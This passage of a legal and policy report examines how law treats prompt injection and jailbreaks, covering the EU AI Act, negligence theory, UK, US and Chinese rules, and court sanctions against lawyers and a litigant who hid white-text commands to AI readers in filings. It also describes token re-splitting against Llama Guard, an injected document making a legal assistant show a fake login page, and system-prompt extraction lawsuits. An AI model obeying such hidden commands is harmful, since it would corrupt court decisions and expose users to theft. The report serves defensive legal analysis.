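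The code also contains a safe harbour. Signatories may not take legal or technical action against independent external evaluators who follow its rules, which include not deliberately accessing confidential user data in violation of EU law. A company can normally delay publication of evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. The safe harbour covers evaluators who receive access from a company to monitor a released model, so it may not cover researchers who test the service without an invitation.

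Under the 2026 amendment, signing the code creates no presumption that a company complies with Article 55. A company that neither signs the code nor follows a harmonised standard has to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

The duties also cover only systemic risks. The code requires every signatory to consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon clearly falls under these duties, but an injection that makes an agent overpay a single invoice probably doesn't.

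The code's examples of safeguards include filtering inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse, and limiting access to approved users. It doesn't require signing or encrypting prompts.

The code's security measures against theft stop applying to an open-weight model once its weights are public, since there is nothing left to steal. Signatories must still have robust safeguards and take account of how they release the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip re-encoding or train away the refusals, so a careful provider would have to judge before release whether the risk is acceptable without those safeguards.

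### Foreseeable jailbreaks of image generators

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned some systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if it designs a system for this purpose. It also breaks the rule if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The ban applies to far more companies than Article 55 but covers only these two kinds of content.

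Under the amendment's explanatory notes, safeguards should account for foreseeable methods of circumvention that need no significant technical modification, and providers should correct those that people observe or report. The notes' examples of suitable measures include refusal training, prompt guardrails and content classifiers.

A suffix that users can copy from a website and paste into an image generator would probably count as foreseeable circumvention. Fine-tuning an open-weight model to remove its refusals would probably be a significant modification, so the provider would be less likely to be liable. Submitting an unusual token split falls between these cases because it leaves the model unchanged but requires a search program and an interface that accepts token identifiers.

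Providers need to test for these weaknesses, and the testing could itself produce illegal material. The notes on child sexual abuse material allow for legitimate red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find its flaws, but only if national law provides a suitable defence.

### Are language models compatible with security law?

Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, argues that systems based on language models can't meet existing security rules at all. Besides Article 15, the paper considers the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2, an EU directive on the security of organisations in sectors such as energy, banking and health. It begins with five norms that security engineers follow:

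1. Don't rely on secrecy for the core of a system.
2. Follow best practice.
3. Ideally, use state-of-the-art defences.
4. Understand every component and its possible weaknesses.
5. Keep the system available when people need it.

Ludvigsen argues that language models violate these norms because they give wrong answers and because outsiders can't inspect most of their data and structure. The legal requirements largely follow the same norms, so the models fail to meet the requirements too. The paper is mainly about models that write security software or help to run it, although its conclusion is worded much more broadly.

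The argument about errors is strong when a model is the only barrier. Ludvigsen points out that even 99% accuracy isn't enough for a system that handles thousands of queries a second. At 1,000 queries a second, a 1% error rate would mean ten errors a second, or 864,000 a day. An attacker can also make errors more common, as Geh and colleagues did by re-splitting the requests that Llama Guard checked.

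The argument about secrecy is weaker. The first norm, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works. Keeping a model's design secret violates this principle only if the system's security depends on the secret. Yang and colleagues' encoder satisfies the principle because an attacker who knows every detail of it still can't type a control token. A defence that depends on hidden wording in the system message violates the principle.

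The legal conclusion goes too far because Article 15 sets requirements for the whole system, and the language model is only one part of it. A gate like Weng and colleagues' can block unauthorised actions whatever the model outputs. Ludvigsen accepts that such secondary systems are a possible solution, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that these models cannot satisfy the law.

Article 15 also requires "appropriate" security, and measures against adversarial examples only "where appropriate". Ludvigsen describes this as weaker than the state-of-the-art standard in NIS2. A weaker standard is easier to meet, so this counts against the paper's conclusion, at least for the AI Act.

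The paper reports no experiments of its own, and the studies it cites on coding assistants date from 2022 and 2023. Its argument is best read as a reason not to rely on a language model alone to protect anything important. Following that advice would affect many current products, which rely mainly on a guard classifier or the model's own refusal.

### Negligence and the Guess settlement

The United States already uses consumer-protection law against companies with poor security. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 2003 it reached a settlement with the clothing company Guess, whose website was vulnerable to SQL injection. Khanna proposes a similar duty for companies that deploy AI agents. They would have to take reasonable precautions against indirect prompt injection, and a victim could sue them for negligence if they didn't.

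The Guess case is a weaker precedent than it seems. The FTC's announcement described it as a case about "false claims" concerning information security. Guess had told customers that it always kept their data encrypted, when it did not. The case therefore supports action against a company that advertises its agent as secure against injection and leaves it exposed, but it is less help against one that made no promises about security. The case also settled, so no court ruled on the question.

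Prompt injection is also technically harder to prevent than SQL injection. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives its instructions and any outside text in one sequence. Khanna quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". A duty to prevent every injection would therefore amount to a ban on agents that read outside text, but a duty to take reasonable precautions could still work.

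A well-known test from American negligence law, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, shows how a court might decide what is reasonable. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm that it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a company's agent meets 100 forged tool results a year, and each successful attack costs a customer $500. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3.8 27B, their encoder reduced the success rate of this attack from 66.2% to 14.5%. It would therefore prevent about 52 successful attacks and save roughly $26,000 a year. If it cost $5,000 a year to install and maintain, leaving it out would be negligent under this test.

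The calculation is much harder in practice because few companies know how many attacks their agents face, and attackers would change their methods once the encoder was in place. A victim would also have to show that the missing precaution caused the loss. Even then, American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, so many victims might have to rely on a contract.

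A fair rule would divide the duty between the deployer and the model's developer, making each responsible for the precautions it controls. A deployer can usually limit what an agent may do and require confirmation before a payment, but it can't change how a closed model was trained. The developer can improve the training but doesn't know which accounts the deployer has connected.

Khanna also suggests stricter oversight for agents that can change files or run programs, citing the EU's list of high-risk systems. That list, in Annex III, classifies systems mainly by their purpose, so an agent is not high-risk under it merely because it can delete a company's backups. Khanna's proposal would therefore go beyond the EU's approach.

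### Britain: voluntary codes and a proposed crime

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names indirect prompt injection as a risk that sets AI apart from other software. The code is voluntary, but the government wants to use it as the basis for an international standard. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) summarises one of the code's principles as designing systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs. The principle applies to developers and system operators.

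Separate guidance, the UK government's *AI Insights*, says that failure to protect users adequately is "a breach of duty", but cites no statute or case to support this legal-sounding claim. It recommends using automated tests and repeating safety checks after every change of model, because safeguards rarely transfer fully from one model to another. It also warns against defences that depend on keeping details secret, such as where the user's text appears in the prompt.

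Amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill, which the House of Lords approved on 18 March 2026, would go much further by making it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) describes two versions of the offence. For adult users, it covers content that promotes terrorism, violence, or threats to national security or public safety. For users under 18, it also covers pornography and other content harmful to children, such as encouragement of suicide or eating disorders. Companies would have to assess and address the risks before release, and offenders could face up to five years in prison.

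If such a law made a company liable whenever its chatbot produced forbidden content, one successful jailbreak suffix could make its developers criminally liable. The law would work more like the EU's rule on foreseeable circumvention if a proper risk assessment were enough to avoid liability. RPC similarly asks how far companies can be expected to foresee the effects of their technology.

The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates online services, and RPC expected it to oppose the amendments in the House of Commons. RPC's article, dated 11 June 2026, describes the amendments as still awaiting that stage but also refers to a "Crime and Policing Act 2026". The article leaves unclear whether the Act includes them, so this report treats them as a proposal.

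### The United States and China

American rules for developers focus more on disclosure than on a required level of resistance to manipulation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased weights. It sets no maximum success rate for jailbreaks. A developer could comply by accurately describing safeguards that later turn out to be weak.

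Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed a federal bill on AI agents involved in hacking, while prosecutors in Florida are testing whether existing criminal law can apply. RPC reports that the prosecutors have sent OpenAI criminal subpoenas over information ChatGPT gave a gunman before an attack at Florida State University. Their investigation concerns the chatbot's answers, whether or not the user manipulated it.

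China regulates the content of a model's answers more directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing it, report the matter to the authorities, and correct the model, for example through further training. A jailbreak that produces such content can therefore oblige the provider to correct the model.

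A technical document published by China's cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024 is unusual in setting numerical thresholds. Under it, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The second limit prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. But a model could refuse 95% of the first set in plain wording and still answer most of those questions after someone adds an adversarial suffix, so passing the test is weak evidence of resistance to manipulation unless the questions include attacks.

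## What courts have done so far

Courts imposed the first sanctions for prompt injection on people who hid instructions in their own court papers, not on developers. In the two leading cases, from Brazil and Connecticut in 2026, the hidden instructions were ordinary words in white type on a white page, with no adversarial suffix, forged control token or unusual token split.

Hidden sentences reach the model along with the visible text because software usually extracts the characters from a document and ignores their colour and size. The cases matter for token manipulation because judges used existing rules on honest litigation to punish the use of text addressed to a machine, without having to decide whether anyone had gained unauthorized access to a computer.

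### A hidden sentence in a Brazilian labour claim

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, fined two lawyers whose petition contained a sentence in white text telling any AI to contest the claim superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever other commands it received. The R$842,500 claim was an ordinary one for overtime and other unpaid wages, according to Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha*.

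The lawyers probably aimed the sentence at the defendant's AI tool more than the court's, since it is the defendant who contests a claim. But the defendant never responded to the lawsuit, so there was no defence for it to weaken. The court decided the case by default, partly in the worker's favour.

Accounts differ on who found the sentence. Sagin writes that the judge's office noticed it while examining the file and changed the text colour to read it. Marques, in *Prompt injection*, credits Galileu, an AI system that helps Brazilian labour courts draft rulings. Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, add that Galileu stopped the text before the model processed it. Both versions could be partly true if the software flagged the sentence and the judge then checked the document.

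No account shows that a model followed such an instruction. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Rizzo on Adversarial Filings* (2026), the legal scholar Amedeo Rizzo writes that the public record doesn't show whether Galileu followed the instruction or whether the judgment changed.

The court relied on Article 77 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure, which allows a fine of up to 20% of a claim's value for an "act against the dignity of justice", a serious abuse of court proceedings. It set the fine at 10%, or about R$84,250 (roughly $16,000), made the two lawyers jointly liable, and reported them to the state bar. In the court's view, the lawyers committed the offence when they filed the document, whether or not anyone used AI to read it.

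One paragraph of Article 77 normally protects lawyers from these fines and leaves their discipline to the bar. The judge reasoned that the paragraph protects a lawyer's independence in representing a client, and that sabotaging the court's tools is not representation. Sagin finds this reasoning sound, but it makes the protection depend on how badly a judge thinks the lawyer behaved, and a higher court might not accept that.

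### White type in Connecticut

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the New York Bariatric Group, a medical company, in the Connecticut Superior Court. The chief clerk had denied his request for a default ruling against the company. On 24 July 2026, Elliott filed another motion with hidden text instructing any AI model to agree with the filing and work towards reversing the clerk's decision.

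Judge Walter Spader found the hidden text without special software, after reading the filings on paper and noticing more white space than in Elliott's other documents (Bush and Gray, *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, 2026). He ordered Elliott to explain. Elliott responded by hiding more text, this time a line of nonsense, a greeting and a link to a video (Techdirt, *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, 2026).

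At the hearing, Elliott said the original instructions were an audit of the court's AI systems and the later messages were a joke. Spader did not believe him. In passages quoted in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), the judge observed that Elliott could have addressed AI readers in plain, visible words, and treated his hiding of the text as evidence of a malicious purpose. Hiding text in white type may therefore help to prove intent, as an adversarial suffix can.

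Connecticut had adopted an AI rule in June 2026, but it requires people to verify AI output and doesn't mention manipulated input. Spader relied instead on older law: the good-faith certification that accompanies every filing, the duty of candour, and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, in which one side speaks to the judge without the other's knowledge.

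On 6 August, Spader withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically and required him to file on paper, in person. Spader called this the narrowest measure that would reliably work. It suits the offence because white text is invisible on a printed page, so software can't read it. The case continues. Bush and Gray believe this is the first US decision to impose sanctions for a prompt injection aimed at a court.

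The instructions affected no ruling because the court doesn't use AI to review filings, but Spader wrote that "the wrong lies in the attempt." He does use AI for other work, and had Google's Gemini translate the Parauapebas decision, which he cited as an illustration.

Elliott later told Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, that it was hard to identify any abuse. He argued that either the court had no AI system to read the text, or it had one and the audit would reveal it. This leaves out the most worrying possibility, that a tool follows the instruction and nobody notices. The tool might also belong to the opposing lawyers.

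### Eighty-three cases in Brazil

By November 2026, Brazilian courts had identified 83 cases of hidden commands, according to a count by the television programme *Fantástico* reported in RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026). The count includes only detected attempts, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is or how often it works.

A state judge in Paraíba imposed fines of R$32,800 in June (PB Agora, *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos*, 2026), and an appeal judge refused to suspend them (PB Agora, *Caso inédito*, 2026). In Rondônia, the bar provisionally suspended a lawyer before it had formally received the court's complaint (Rondônia Dinâmica, *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection*, 2026). A labour tribunal in Bahia sanctioned another lawyer after Galileu detected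 a prompt injection attempt (OECD, *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System*, 2026).

The Supreme Court found its first case in September. A lawyer had hidden more than 400 words of favourable arguments, along with the outcome he wanted, in an appeal about a public job. The court's technology office alerted Justice Cristiano Zanin. The lawyer admitted this and said he had acted out of distress after lower courts failed to consider his argument. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reports that Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted for a fine of R$3,242, twice the monthly minimum wage. Zanin added that he doesn't use AI to analyse cases.

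A few days later, Moraes fined a different lawyer R$5,000 over a petition with a hidden command to deny all of GPT's commands. Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, reports that the lawyer denied inserting it and said a colleague had given him the finished document. He has appealed. His defence is at least possible, since people can pass on text they cannot see, such as invisible Unicode characters. The Parauapebas court avoided this problem by holding lawyers responsible for everything in a petition they sign. That may be fair for a fine, but a criminal conviction would normally require proof that the lawyer knew about the hidden command.

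Moraes also asked federal prosecutors to consider whether the lawyer had committed a crime. They may not need a hacking offence, since Sagin points to Article 347 of Brazil's Penal Code, on procedural fraud, which carries up to two years in prison. It applies to someone who artificially alters a place, thing or person during a case to mislead a judge or an expert. A model is neither a judge nor an expert, so prosecutors would presumably have to show that the lawyer meant to mislead the judge through the model. Sagin calls using this article controversial.

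Courts are treating hidden commands more severely than careless use of AI. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), which is guidance for judges in Minas Gerais, classifies hidden commands as deliberate procedural fraud. Spader similarly distinguished Elliott, who he considered had acted on purpose, from a Connecticut lawyer he considered negligent. The state's supreme court had sanctioned that lawyer for citing cases an AI had invented.

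### Rizzo's two-sided framework

In *Adversarial Filings* (posted November 2026), Rizzo argues that these cases reveal a gap between procedural law, which governs the people in a case and the documents they submit, and AI regulation, which governs how organisations design, deploy and secure their systems. A hidden command in a court filing concerns both, because the filer may submit the document but uses it to seek control of a computer system without the court's permission.

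The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, so the duty in Article 15 to resist manipulation should apply to these systems from December 2027. But that duty refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and a litigant is authorised to file. On Rizzo's view, the filer has permission to address the court but not to instruct its software. A regulator could use the same reasoning to treat the filer as unauthorised under Article 15.

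Rizzo proposes that litigants be responsible for machine-directed content they have no authority to include, and that courts be responsible for making reasonable preparations against attacks. A litigant could be at fault even if the attack failed, and that fault would not excuse a court with poor security. Sanctions and remedies would depend on how far the attack is shown to have got. The table applies Rizzo's five stages to an imaginary court that uses AI to summarise filings.

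| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Exposure | The model receives a hidden instruction to ignore the other side's evidence |
| Compromise | The model follows it and leaves a document out of the summary |
| Procedural influence | A clerk relies on the summary and doesn't put the case forward for a hearing |
| Decisional effect | The judge reaches a different decision |
| Systemic propagation | Other systems reuse the faulty summary in later cases |

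As far as anyone knows, Elliott's instructions did not even reach the first stage. The Parauapebas sentence may not have either, if Galileu stopped it before the model received it. Both courts punished the attempt, which is consistent with Rizzo's framework, but neither had to decide what to do about a judgment influenced by an injection. Sagin suggests that in Brazil, proof of such influence could open a dispute over whether the decision is valid.

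That proof would be hard to obtain without good records, because a court would need the original file, the exact input to the model and the summary. In 2025, Rondônia's courts recommended keeping detailed logs and running security tests before a system goes into use. In 2026, Brazil's National Council of Justice approved national guidance on hidden commands (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, *Nota Técnica*, 2026).

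In December 2025, the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a document and gave it to Vincent, an AI assistant for lawyers. When asked for quotations from the document, Vincent displayed a fake login page that would have sent the user's password to an attacker, according to Lee and Wood. The company behind Vincent fixed the flaw after PromptArmor reported it.

Sagin says Brazilian courts rely mostly on human review of AI output rather than technical filters. Reviewing only the output is a weak safeguard because a summary can look accurate even when it leaves something out. A court can also check documents when they arrive by comparing the words visible on each page with the text that software extracts. Bush and Gray recommend this check for lawyers too, but they warn that scanned and accessible documents often contain hidden text for good reasons. A mismatch should therefore lead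 to a closer look rather than automatic rejection of the document.

### Lawsuits over extracted instructions and bypassed filters

Companies have also gone to court over the manipulation of their models. In *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, filed in a Massachusetts federal court on 20 June 2025, OpenEvidence alleges that prompt injection was used to extract its AI trade secrets. It had made similar allegations against another competitor, Pathway Medical, earlier that year.

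According to Bush and Gray, a system message can be a trade secret if it is valuable because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. The owner must also show that the defendant obtained it by improper means. Taking apart a lawfully bought product is allowed, but Bush and Gray think deceiving a model into revealing its instructions would probably be improper. They cite *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court recognised that people can exploit even a public interface.

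Under this approach, the company doesn't have to show that the defendant got past an access restriction, which is what makes hacking claims over jailbreaks so difficult. But if a model reveals its instructions to anyone who asks a few times, the company may struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to keep them secret. Bush and Gray wrote in September 2026 that no court had definitively decided whether prompt injection counts as reverse engineering.

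In December 2024, Microsoft filed a lawsuit in Virginia alleging that the defendants used stolen customer keys to enter its Azure OpenAI service, and software to get around the service's content filters. Its claims included violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Using a stolen key is much like using a stolen password, so a court could find for Microsoft without deciding whether getting past the filters was also a violation.

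Bush and Gray cite no court ruling that manipulating a model exceeds authorized access. They mention computer access claims only as one option, along with fraud and unfair competition, against people who aren't bound by the professional rules for lawyers.
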